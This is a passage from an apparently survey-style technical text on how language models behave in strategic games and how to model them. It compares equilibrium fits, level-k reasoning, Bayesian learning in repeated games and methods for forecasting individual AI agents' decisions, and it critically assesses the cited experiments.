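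In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 and every slack set to 0.3, the theory predicts that both agents cooperate 2.9 percent of the time, exactly one cooperates 48.3 percent of the time, and neither cooperates 48.8 percent of the time. Each agent cooperates with probability 0.27, so if their choices were independent, both would cooperate 7.3 percent of the time. The theory therefore predicts that the agents' choices are correlated even though the game has no mediator.

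The next table gives the average relative entropy between the observed frequencies and each theory's best fit in the twelve games. Zero is a perfect fit.

| Who plays | Cases | Correlated version | Logit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 12 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Two language models | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| A person and a language model | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The correlated version has a clear advantage with people, a 3 percent advantage with language models, and a disadvantage in the mixed cases. Zhao and colleagues built the mixed cases by multiplying frequencies from the two sets of data, not by having people play language models. Multiplying the frequencies makes the choices independent, as the logit version assumes.

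Neither theory describes these language models well. The errors differ much more between rows than between columns. An error of 0.235 means that the theory assigns the observed outcomes, on a geometric average, 21 percent less probability than their actual frequency. For people, the shortfall is under half a percent. With 200 pairs of choices in each language-model case, chance would contribute less than 0.01 to the error.

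### Extra parameters and independent choices

Part of the new theory's advantage comes from its flexibility. In a two-action game it has four slacks, one for each action of each agent, while the logit version has a single λ. Three numbers are enough to describe any joint distribution over the four outcomes. Zhao and colleagues also fitted restricted versions to the human data. With one slack for everybody, and so as many parameters as logit, the average error is 0.0072, compared with 0.0093 for logit. With one slack per agent it is 0.0057, and with all four it is 0.0040. The added parameters therefore account for about 60 percent of the full theory's improvement over logit. Even with four slacks the theory cannot fit everything, and in one game its error is 0.026 while logit's is 0.0002.

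The paper reports this breakdown only for people. For language models, it gives the four-slack results. Their fit was measured on the same data used to choose the slacks, so the 3 percent advantage could come entirely from the extra parameters.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the six language models in seven two-agent games with three, five or seven actions. They report that the correlated version fits better in 111 of 147 pairings and logit in 24, with 12 undecided. The results for two of the games cannot be right as reported. At λ = 0, logit predicts that all nine outcomes of a three-action game are equally likely, and the error of that prediction cannot exceed ln 9, or 2.2. Yet the paper gives an average error of 10.6 for the best logit fit in the three-action game. In one of the five-action games, the limit is 3.2 and the reported average is 7.4. The fitting procedure evidently missed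 better values of λ, so the 36 pairings in these two games that favour the correlated version are unreliable evidence. In the other five games, the correlated version fits better in 75 of 105 pairings and worse in 18, using 10 or 14 slacks where logit uses one λ. It also fits better in all 56 comparisons in a three-agent game, with an average error of 0.50 against logit's 0.63.

Logit does better in some of the games where GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini play each other or themselves. In the three-action game, these pairs choose the equilibrium actions 98 to 99 percent of the time. Logit can reproduce this concentration with a high λ, but the correlated version always gives the most spread-out distribution that its limits allow.

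It is also unclear what could make these language models' choices correlated. For two choices to be correlated, something must vary from one pair to the next and affect both. In the human experiments this could be the group. Suppose both sides choose action A with probability 0.8 in half the groups and 0.2 in the other half. Both then choose A 34 percent of the time in the pooled data, compared with 25 percent for independent choices, although nobody in any group coordinates. The language models ran in separate requests with no common signal, and Zhao and colleagues formed some of the pairs afterwards from decisions collected separately. Apart from chance, a correlation could come only from a condition that changed between requests, such as the labels on the actions or an update to the provider's system.

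If the choices are independent, a fixed probability of each action for each language model in each role should fit better than either theory. In a two-action game, this simpler description needs two numbers per pairing, and the remaining error, due to chance, would be about 0.0025, roughly a hundredth of the error of either equilibrium theory. It would not explain why the model chooses as it does, and the probabilities would have to be measured again for each game. Still, a theory of language-model policies should at least come close to its accuracy.

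### What a fitted λ measures

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, ran this kind of comparison on choices they had not used for fitting. In their bluffing game, two agents each receive a private value from 1 to 6 and claim that value or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points. Each agent also sets a threshold at which it will challenge the other's claim. If a challenge catches a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the accusation is false, the challenger loses 2 points and the accused gains 2.

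Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed an equilibrium in which agents with a value of 1 or 2 always bluff and all others are honest. The language models bluffed at rates from 11 to 73 percent. A single bluffing rate for each language model predicted its held-out choices at least as well as every equilibrium and quantal response model they tried.

The same data yield values of λ from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o mini. These values depend on several things besides rationality, including the unit of payment. Since λ multiplies payoffs, converting the payoffs from dollars to cents divides λ by 100 without changing any choice, so values from games with different payoff scales are not comparable.

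It also depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a language model's scores for two answers happened to equal κ times their payoffs. The program would then choose with probabilities proportional to exp(κu(a)/T), and a researcher fitting the logit rule would find

λ = κ/T

If κ is 1 and the payoffs differ by 2, the model picks the better answer 88 percent of the time at T = 1 and 98 percent of the time at T = 0.5. The fitted λ doubles although the model's preferences are the same. Choices at one temperature cannot separate κ from T, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected all their main data at T = 1. They also ran ten games at each of four temperatures with Claude Haiku 4.5. The bluffing rates were 57, 65, 50 and 55 percent from the lowest temperature to the highest, each with a standard error of about 5 points, which is too imprecise to show how temperature affects bluffing. Many language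 models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so temperature affects every step of that text, and its effect on the final choice need not follow a simple formula.

Estimating λ also requires the researcher to have the right payoffs. In a 15-round prisoner's dilemma, six language models had an estimated λ of 0, which would normally mean that they chose at random. But about 90 percent of the valid responses in that game were cooperative. The estimate is zero because the fitting formula gave cooperation a lower value than defection on average, and λ cannot be negative. An agent that reliably prefers cooperation therefore gets the same estimate as one that chooses at random. For the bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun acknowledge that the formula used payoffs from an earlier description of the game, which differ from those given to the language models.

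Recording errors can also be mistaken for strategy. Pechon-Elkins and Chun limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. The program replaced each empty answer with a fixed move. In the bluffing game, this happened in 99.5 percent of Kimi K2's turns and 86 percent of GPT-5 mini's. In the prisoner's dilemma, an empty answer counted as defection, and the first version of the paper described Kimi K2 as timing its defections strategically. The researchers found the error themselves and withdrew that conclusion.

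The wording of the prompt affected GPT-4o mini far more than Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o mini bluffed on 8 percent of low values when the prompt described the game as a story about claims and challenges, 67 percent when it used formal language and 65 percent when it listed only the payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on 58 or 59 percent under all three prompts. The cause is uncertain because the prompts also differed in other ways. For example, only the story version used the word "bluff". Because the payoffs were the same under all three prompts, no theory based on payoffs alone can predict GPT-4o mini's choices with a single λ.

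### Fixed levels of reasoning

Another way to describe language models in games is level-k reasoning, in which each model takes a certain number of reasoning steps and stops. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested this description on Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. One of the two games was Nagel's guessing game, in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess.

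People's first guesses spread over several levels, but each Qwen model mostly gave one or two answers. The largest guessed 44.44 at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.3, with almost no variation. Raising the temperature has little effect when one answer's score is far above the rest. Where a higher temperature did widen the spread, the guesses still centred on one answer. Temperature adds noise to each choice separately, whereas much of the variation among people comes from lasting differences between them. Mixing agents with different sizes and settings worked better, raising Teo's measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

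The evidence that larger models reason more deeply is mixed. Guesses fell steadily with size only after Teo excluded two of the six models. One was the largest, whose guess of 44.44 lies between the usual guesses for level 0 and level 1. The other, with 3 billion parameters, guessed about 0.9 when its weights were stored with 4 bits each and 44.5 when they were stored with 8 bits each.

Teo's other game lasts ten rounds. Four agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot, which pays every agent 0.4 tokens for each token it receives. People start by contributing about half their tokens and then cut back by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, but the language models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. When the prompt stated the others' average contribution, the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token the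 others gave, which is close to the human range. It also contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but when the prompt announced the final round, it cut its contribution in that round at only one temperature.

Teo concludes that these models retrieve a level of reasoning suited to the kind of game and then keep it. The steady contributions are evidence of a fixed policy, but weaker evidence of a level of reasoning, because an agent that habitually contributes half would produce them too.

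Not all language models reason at a fixed level. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested four newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They first looked for games in which every level chooses a different action, so that an agent's action reveals its level. Some games don't meet this requirement. For example, if two agents divide a pile of goods and each claims whatever it expects the other to leave, a level-1 agent claims what level 0 leaves. A level-2 agent then claims the same goods as level 0, so the claim can't distinguish the two levels.

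In one of their new games, five agents form a ring. Each agent asks for a number from 1 to 20 and receives it. An agent gets a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than its left neighbour and a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than its right neighbour. If level 0 asks for 20, levels 1 to 9 ask for 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A language model cannot get these right by subtracting 3 every time, and the answers are unlikely to be in its training data.

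When the prompt described how deeply the opponents reasoned, the four language models adjusted accurately, even at levels far beyond what people usually reach. Their mistakes came from taking the wrong number of reasoning steps, and rarely from miscalculating a best response. They did much worse when they had to infer the level from 30 of an opponent's past actions, and the size of the drop varied widely between games. Inferring a hidden cause from actions therefore seems harder for these models than responding to a cause they know.

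Part of the drop may come from the scoring. Zhang and Sarkar drew the past actions from a noisy choice rule but counted only the best response to the action the opponent would choose without noise as correct. In the ring game, even at the highest precision they used, a level-4 opponent asks for 18 only about 39 percent of the time. If both neighbours keep playing that way, asking for 20 earns 20.0 on average, while 15, the answer scored as correct, earns about 19.2. An agent that inferred the opponent's policy perfectly and maximised its expected payoff would answer 20 and be marked wrong.

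### Sampling a hypothesis and responding to it

In a repeated game, an agent has to keep revising its beliefs about the other agent. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but was unforgiving, defecting for the rest of the game after a single defection by the other agent. In a coordination game where each side prefers a different meeting point, it failed to adapt to an opponent that took turns. Its behaviour changed when the prompt gave it more information about the opponent, or asked it to predict the opponent's next action before choosing its own. Asking for a prediction made it better at taking turns, so at least part of the problem was a failure to act on predictions it could make.

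Kang asks when agents of this kind will reach an equilibrium without special training. Earlier theorems assume that an agent averages over everything it believes about the others and then chooses the best action. Kang considers this unrealistic for language models, whose answers are random samples, and analyses a simpler procedure:

1. The agent starts with a finite list of policies that the others might be following, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each round.
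2. It draws one policy from the list at random, according to those probabilities.
3. It follows a best response to that policy.

Responding to a single draw can cost the agent something. If pₖ is the probability of the k-th policy on the list and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss compared with the best plan under the agent's full beliefs is at most

1 − Σₖ pₖ²

This limit is the chance that two independent draws differ. With two policies at 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.18, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.02. The loss disappears as the agent becomes sure of one policy. Doubt between policies also causes no loss if every plan would be equally good from then on under any of them.

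The theorem states that, with probability one, there comes a round after which play is always close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. "Close" refers to the probabilities of future actions, with near rounds counting for more than distant ones. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. It requires that

- all agents see every action;
- each agent's list includes the policy the others actually follow, with positive probability;
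- the evidence eventually rules out every policy on the list that would call for different planning;
- agents carry out the plans they select;
- the game lies outside Norman's MM\* class, which excludes matching pennies.

The second condition is the most demanding. Kang points out that even an agent that keeps learning has a fixed rule for turning histories into actions, so others could in principle learn it. But the list must then contain the whole rule, including how the agent updates, samples and responds. If two agents each choose from a short list of simple strategies in this way, neither follows a simple strategy until its beliefs settle. Nachbar's theorems concern this difficulty, which Kang's result avoids by assumption.

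Kang also proves a weaker result for agents that look only one round ahead, as when a prompt asks for a prediction and then an action. If they learn to predict each other, they end up in an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both defect because neither considers future punishment.

An extension covers agents that do not know their own payoffs. After each round, an agent sees everyone's actions but only its own payoff, which includes random noise. It keeps a second list, of possible payoff tables, and draws from both lists before it plans. If it gives probability α to policies that would mislead its planning and δ to payoff tables that would do the same, its loss is at most 2α + 4δ. Both α and δ shrink to zero under conditions like those above. Foster and Young's impossibility result also involves private payoffs, but they come from a continuous range, in games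 like matching pennies. Kang avoids this result by requiring a finite list that contains the true payoffs and by excluding such games.

### Tests with two copies of one language model

Kang tested the procedure with Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games: the prisoner's dilemma, the coordination game, a contest between two shops running promotions, one in which a helper's support may discourage the recipient from working, and one in which a seller can secretly lower a product's quality. For each game and method, two copies of the model played 20 matches of at least 200 rounds. In the first method, the model chose an action directly, with its usual reasoning switched off. In the second, it first predicted the opponent's next action. In the third, it inferred which strategy from a list the opponent was using, and the surrounding program simulated possible replies and picked the best.

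When any equilibrium action counted as a success, the second and third methods scored 100 percent in every game in rounds 190 to 200. Direct choice did too, except in the seller's game, where it scored 0. This is an easy test, since in the prisoner's dilemma both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count.

A harder test counted only the actions on one particular cooperative path, such as taking turns in the coordination game.

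| Game | Direct choice | Predict, then act | Sample and respond | Sample and respond, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0% | 0% | 100% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 72.7% |
| Promotions | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75.9% |
| Helper and recipient | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 79.1% |
| Seller and buyer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75.0% |

When the payoffs were unknown, direct choice scored between 0 and 10 percent, and predicting first scored between 0 and 15 percent.

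The difference is large and agrees with the theory, since the two simpler methods do not plan beyond the next round. But the prompt described the cooperative path and told each copy to expect the other to follow it. Kang therefore interprets the result as evidence that the agents can carry out such a plan once they hold favourable beliefs. It is weaker evidence that they can discover one. The program that simulated the replies also accounts for some of the difference, because the other two methods had no such program.

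Using two copies of one model makes the task easier still. Both copies had the same training, the same list of strategies and the same description of the target, so each had good reason to expect the other's choices. Agents from different companies might have different lists, and one agent's policy might not be on the other's list. The tests do not include such a pairing, although the paper is motivated by a market of independently built agents.

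Public actions matter just as much. In the prisoner's dilemma, the target strategy answers a defection with three rounds of punishment, which the offender accepts without retaliating. This works because both agents always agree on who defected. If each agent misread the other's action once in a hundred rounds on average, the chance of at least one misreading within 200 rounds would be 98 percent. The agent that misread would begin a punishment, which the other would see as an unprovoked defection and punish in turn. Kang's theorem does not cover games in which agents can misread each other's actions, as they usually can in a partially observable stochastic game.

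## Experiments on forecasting what an AI agent will do

The experiments with language models mostly measured how often a model takes each action in a game, but someone about to bargain with a particular agent needs to know what that agent will do next. Researchers have worked on this problem since at least 1951, when George Brown described *fictitious play*, in which an agent expects others to repeat their past actions with the same frequencies. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys the methods that followed. These differ in whether the other agent can choose at random, whether its behaviour can change, and how much of that behaviour the forecaster can observe.

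### Three sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the forecaster cannot see the agent's private state, because the agent chooses at random, or because the agent's policy has changed. More observation helps to reveal a private state, but it doesn't help to predict the outcome of a future random draw. Observations from before a policy change can mislead the forecaster.

On the shared server with λ = 1 and traffic at 0.5, an urgent agent sends with probability 0.731. The best single guess for a forecaster who knows this policy exactly and can see that the agent is urgent is "send", which is wrong 26.9 percent of the time. If forecasters are scored only by counting wrong guesses, this one gets the same score as one who was certain that the agent would send.

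Forecasters therefore do better to state probabilities. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, which is 1 if the action happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by stating the true probability. For the urgent agent, a forecast of 0.731 has an expected score of 0.197, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.269 for a forecast of 1.

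If half the agents are urgent and the forecaster can't tell which, the best forecast is 0.5, with an expected score of 0.25. Of that score, 0.053 comes from the hidden state and 0.197 from randomness. If the agents were exact best responders, the same forecast would also score 0.25, but all of it would come from the hidden state. A forecaster who could see each agent's urgency would then score 0. We therefore can't tell from the score alone how much of the error a better forecaster could remove.

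### Bargaining with an unfamiliar agent

*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests forecasts of individual agents in two games. In bargaining, two agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, each with a written message, and delay usually shrinks what they receive. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of an item, and in some settings neither knows what the item is worth to the other. The forecaster sees the offers and messages but no private values. It predicts whether the target agent will accept an offer and what that agent will propose on its own turn.

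The training data came from more than 60,000 games among 13 language models with identical instructions. The agents to be predicted came from a student competition in December 2025, in which 34 teams built agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. These agents differed in their prompts, control logic and fixed rules. Each team's version at each stage counted as a separate agent, giving 91 in total. For each agent, the forecaster received K complete earlier games as evidence.

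The method turns every decision into a row of a table. Some columns describe the game, such as the round, the current offer and earlier offers. Others summarise the latest messages in five numbers. A third group comes from a small language model, the *Observer*, which processes the game and the dialogue as if it were about to make the target's decision. The researchers discard its answer and keep its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing that answer. (Engineers call these its "hidden state", which is different from an agent's private state.) The last columns identify the agent. TabPFN, a model trained in advance to complete tables, then receives up to 3,000 decisions by the 13 language models, along with those from the target's K games, and predicts the missing outcome.

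For accepted and rejected offers, the paper reports the *AUC*, or area under the curve. This is the probability that the forecaster rated a randomly chosen offer that the target accepted as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen one that it rejected, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These results use Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters, as the Observer.

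| Earlier games of the target (K) | AUC in bargaining | AUC in negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.666 | 0.738 |
| 2 | 0.719 | 0.782 |
| 4 | 0.754 | 0.794 |
| 8 | 0.793 | 0.792 |
| 16 | 0.831 | 0.826 |

Seeing sixteen of an agent's earlier games improved forecasts by 16.5 points in bargaining and 8.8 in negotiation, which is good evidence that these agents differ in lasting ways that a forecaster can learn. But the test was fairly easy, because each version of an agent played under at most five settings of a game, so many of its earlier games had the same rules as the ones the forecaster had to predict.

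The Observer contributed less than the earlier games did. At K = 16 in bargaining, it raised AUC by 4 points, from 0.791. In negotiation, the best of three Observers raised AUC from 0.803 to 0.852. This gain of 4.9 points is less certain, because Gemma added only 2.3 points there and, in a separate comparison, the columns describing the game reached 0.827 by themselves. The Observer also cut the typical error in predicting the size of the next bargaining offer by 14 percent, from $552 to $473 on a $10,000 split. It did not clearly improve predictions of offers in negotiation.

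Shapira and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the current game and the target's K earlier games and asked it for a prediction. At K = 16, its AUC was 0.770 in bargaining and 0.785 in negotiation. For the typical target, its forecasts of bargaining offers were worse than always guessing that target's average offer.

This is partly because the table method also learned from thousands of decisions by other agents, and partly because a language model's answer can omit useful information that its activations contain. Gemma's own probability of accepting predicted the targets' bargaining decisions with an AUC of 0.548, while a classifier that used only Gemma's activations reached 0.701.

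The comparison is weaker evidence of how well a stronger model would do if asked directly, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model and answered with its reasoning switched off. In a small trial with five agents per game, it about matched the table method in bargaining at K = 8 with reasoning switched on (0.860 against 0.857), but still did worse at K = 16 in both games.

An AUC of 0.83 may also be closer to the highest achievable AUC than it looks. On the server with λ = 1, even a forecaster who knew every agent's urgency and exact policy would have an AUC of only 0.731, because the agents choose at random. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for the students' agents.

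AUC depends only on the ranking of forecasts, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. But a seller choosing between a sure $2,000 and an offer that would earn $3,000 if accepted needs to know the probability of acceptance. If that probability is 0.8, the offer is worth $2,400 on average. A forecast of 0.4 would reduce the estimate to $1,200 and lead the seller to take the sure $2,000.

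### Following a rule, inferring a belief and using one

A forecaster may fail because it lacks the evidence, cannot draw the right inference from it, or cannot turn a correct inference into a prediction. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested these abilities separately in repeated matching pennies, presented as hide-and-seek. The opponents were programs that update their beliefs by known rules. The simplest learns how often the other agent picks each action, and more advanced ones model the other agent as learning too. Each program's belief about what the other agent will do determines the probability of its next action. The researchers could therefore compare forecasts with the true probability instead of a single outcome, which removes the q(1 − q) term from the score.

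When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was given the opponent's exact rules and starting state, along with the latest moves, its forecasts were within 0.001 of the true probability in 52 of 54 cases.

GPT-5.4 did much worse when it had only the history of play. Over 24 matches, its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was about 25 percentage points. Asking it to report the opponent's belief as well made no clear difference, and the beliefs it reported were less accurate than answering 0.5 every time. A predictor trained on other matches against the same kinds of opponent had a typical error of 14 percentage points from the same histories. The predictor had the advantage of knowing what such opponents are like, but its result shows that the histories contained information that GPT-5.4 did not extract.

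In six further matches, the researchers replaced GPT-5.4's reported belief with the correct one. The model's typical error fell from 21 points to 12, and the share of its choices that were best responses rose from 66.7 to 96.3 percent. When the researchers instead supplied beliefs shuffled between decisions, its choices were worse than with its own reports, so the content of the beliefs mattered. However, this is an easy test of using a belief, because a simple rule can turn this opponent's belief into a prediction of its move.

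Xie and colleagues found a similar gap in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained to forecast probabilities. Its mean squared error was 0.012 when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 when it did not. The impossibility theorems do not explain the failure, because they concern agents that reason perfectly about each other, while these opponents follow fixed rules that a program can learn.

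### Good play without good forecasts

In matching pennies, an agent's best response depends only on whether its forecast of the probability of heads is above or below 0.5. Suppose an opponent shows heads with probability 0.6. An agent that forecasts 0.95 will make the better choice every time, although its squared error is 0.12. A forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.01 but doesn't help the agent choose.

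Xie and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good replies. Training raised one version's average score as the seeker from −13.5 to 2.3 per 50-round match. Another version, trained to write out a prediction before acting, also played better, but its forecasts had a typical error of 36 points, whereas always answering 0.5 would have given an error of 23. An observer who judged these models by their scores would greatly overestimate how well they predict their opponents.

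A language model can predict an opponent's move correctly and still fail to act on the prediction. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B predicted that move correctly 96.8 percent of the time, but it earned 0.97 points per round less than the best possible play, about the same as choosing at random. Acting on its own predictions would have reduced that shortfall to 0.05 points. Llama 3 70B still fell 0.24 points per round short of the best possible play when the prompt stated the opponent's next move.

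A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason before answering, lost only 0.07 per round, although it predicted the opponent correctly 64 percent of the time. All these models are old, and GPT-5.4 made much better use of the information that Xie and colleagues supplied. But the results of Riemer and colleagues are still a reason to measure forecasts and choices separately, since a language model may produce them through different processes.

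### A partner who is partly out of sight

In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) measured how much hidden information makes a teammate's actions harder to predict. Two copies of a language model controlled a robot and a simulated human doing household tasks together, such as moving plates to the kitchen. The copies could not talk to each other, and each saw only what was in its field of view. In some versions, they could also see what their partner was doing, or pool what they knew about objects, whenever they were in the same room. Before each action, each copy predicted its partner's next action.

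The table gives the percentage of the robot's predictions that named the right type of action, such as picking something up or walking somewhere.

| Language model | Own view only | Objects pooled | Partner visible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8 | 33.3 | 36.1 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.5 | 43.6 | 52.9 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.0 | 49.4 | 48.7 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.9 | 37.1 | 43.8 | 49.0 |

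Hiding both kinds of information lowered accuracy by 6 to 21 points. But in these figures, a prediction counts as correct if it names what the partner is already doing. When the researchers accepted only the partner's next action, accuracy fell by more than a third on average, and seeing the partner helped much less.

They also gave the two Llama models a complete, current map of the objects, but the models still predicted the wrong type of next action more than half the time. Randomness probably explains little of this, because the temperature was zero. The models could not see the partner's context, including its earlier reasoning and its plan, and running the same model as the partner was evidently not enough to make up for that.

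Asking for predictions made the teams less successful in 15 of 16 comparisons. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 82.3 to 75.2 percent when each agent had only its own view, and from 82.4 to 80.0 percent with both kinds of shared information. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that an agent may skip a job because it wrongly expects its partner to do it, though they did not test this. The request also lengthened the prompt and added a description of the partner's possible actions, and either change could have affected the results. In experiments by Akata and colleagues, a similar request helped GPT-4 take turns, so the value of asking seems to depend on the task and on how good the predictions are.

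### When a model of the opponent pays

Earlier systems often assumed that an agent could see what its opponent saw and did. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) describes a program that needed this information only during training, when it learned to reconstruct the other agents' observations and actions from its own. In some tests, it then received about as much reward as a version that could see what the others saw and did.

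In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) had two agents race for seven pieces of food on a grid with walls, where each agent sees only 2 or 5 cells around it. They compared a learning agent that has an extra network for estimating where the opponent is heading with an agent that lacks this network. The network learns from finished games, which reveal where the opponent went.

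The next table shows the average advantage, measured in pieces of food. For the "switched off" columns, the researchers blanked out the estimate after training. All results come from a version of the training method that worked reliably for both agents.

| Opponent | Sees 2 cells | Switched off | Sees 5 cells | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes for the nearest food (used in training) | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
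| Picks food at random (new) | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracks the learning agent (new) | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The estimate helped against opponents that were after the food. It gave almost no advantage against the tracker, because the tracker's destination depends on where the learning agent is going, and the learning agent already knows that. On a second map with food packed closely together, the gain was small whenever the comparison agent had trained well, because losing one piece matters little if another is nearby. A forecast is therefore most valuable when it gives the agent information it lacks and could act on.

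With a less reliable training method, the extra network helped mainly by making training steadier, rather than by providing forecasts during play. On the crowded map with a view of 2 cells, its advantage was 0.57 with the estimate and 0.53 with the estimate blanked. Parts of this evidence are weak, because Petran and Edelkamp ran each version only three times and because blanking the estimate gives the agent an input it never met in training, which may itself hurt performance.

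### Agents that change

Albrecht and Stone listed modelling agents whose behaviour changes as an open problem in 2018, and these experiments mostly avoid it. The opponents in Xie and colleagues' game do learn, but by a fixed rule, so a forecaster who knew the rule could treat the change as part of the opponents' private state. Shapira and colleagues treated each revised version of a student's agent as a new agent, so the K earlier games always came from the version being predicted. In ordinary use, an agent's operator may revise it without telling anyone. Szlatincsán and colleagues point out that companies that serve models over the internet decide which version users get under a given name.

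Suppose the operator of the urgent agent on the server replaces its language model, and the agent's λ rises from 1 to 3. The agent now sends with probability 0.953, but the forecaster still predicts 0.731. The expected Brier score improves from 0.197 to 0.094 because the agent has become less random. About half of the new score is error that an up-to-date forecaster would avoid, so the lower score does not mean that the forecasts have improved.

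Comparing forecasts with observed frequencies would reveal the change. The agent would now send in about 19 of 20 urgent rounds, whereas under the old policy it would send in 19 or more less than 2 percent of the time. Some of the methods that Albrecht and Stone describe give more weight to recent observations because an agent's policy can change. When the policy has not changed, this weighting makes the estimate noisier. An estimate of 0.731 based on only the last 20 urgent rounds would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

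## Simulated populations of learning agents and language models

Someone forecasting a single agent usually gets the true history before each prediction, so one mistake need not lead to another. In a simulated population, a model of the agents generates the whole sequence of decisions without this correction, and *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) notes that an error can change later states. A model could therefore predict individual decisions well but still get the group's outcome wrong.

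### Agents that learn to leave before closing time

Wibault, Forkel and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games*, train agents that know their own state but get only a partial public signal about the crowd, such as a price. Random events such as a recession can also affect everyone at once. An agent's policy depends on its own state and on the history of public signals, which a recurrent neural network condenses into a running summary. Training repeats five steps:

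1. Draw the shared random events for one run of the game.
2. In each round, update the summary with the latest public signal, and compute the probability of each action in each private state.
3. Calculate exactly how the population's distribution moves if everyone follows these probabilities.
4. Work backwards from the last round to find the expected payoff from each private state, averaging exactly over an agent's own luck.
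5. Adjust the network to raise that payoff, treating the crowd's path as fixed.

Step 5 treats the path as fixed because the method searches for a mean-field equilibrium. The exact averages remove much of the randomness that ordinary reinforcement learning gets from sampling rounds, and training was about ten times faster. All agents share one summary, so the computer tracks a distribution over private states instead of private histories, whose number grows exponentially.

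The drawback is that agents forget their own past, which can matter. In one of the paper's examples, a hidden coin toss decides whether all agents switch between states 0 and 1 every round or all stay put. Half the population is always in each state, so the public signal contains no information. An agent can work out the toss after one round if it remembers its previous state, but otherwise it can only guess. Wibault and colleagues expect such cases to matter little in many applications because, for example, an investor's past trades add little information about the economy beyond what past prices provide.

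One of their tests takes place on a beach with 100 positions and lasts 30 rounds. Agents do better close to the bar while it is open, and away from crowds. Halfway through, the bar closes with probability 0.5. If it does, agents directly next to it incur a heavy penalty, starting one round before they can see the closure, so they have to move in advance. They observe the bar's location, whether it is open and the crowd's average position, but not the time.

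Once the crowd has settled, an agent without memory observes the same things in round 14 as in round 10, so its action probabilities must be the same in both. An agent with memory can count the rounds. With both training methods that included memory, the crowd moved away from the bar just before it might close. The methods without memory did not produce this behaviour, and their policies were much more exploitable.

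A second test simulates an economy in which each agent decides how much of its wealth to consume in each of 128 rounds. The agents' total wealth and income determine wages and interest rates, which are the only public signals. Agents with memory learned to spend more just before the end, when saving becomes pointless, which lowered wages and raised interest rates. Agents without memory did not learn to do this, yet the new method and its memoryless counterpart reached similar exploitability.

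Wibault and colleagues say the scores are similar because current prices already reveal most of what agents need to know. Discounting is probably another reason. At the paper's discount factor of 0.95, a payoff in the last round has only 0.15 percent of the weight of one in the first, so what agents do at the end barely affects exploitability. Two policies with nearly the same score would give different forecasts of wages in the final rounds. Wibault and colleagues call the anticipatory behaviour more realistic, but they do not compare either policy with data on people.

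The crowd's path can be calculated from the policy, the rules and the shared random events. But the calculation requires knowing how the policy responds to every history of public signals. The agents learned those responses from the crowd's behaviour, so nobody could have measured them on an agent trained alone.

### Conventions among copies of a language model

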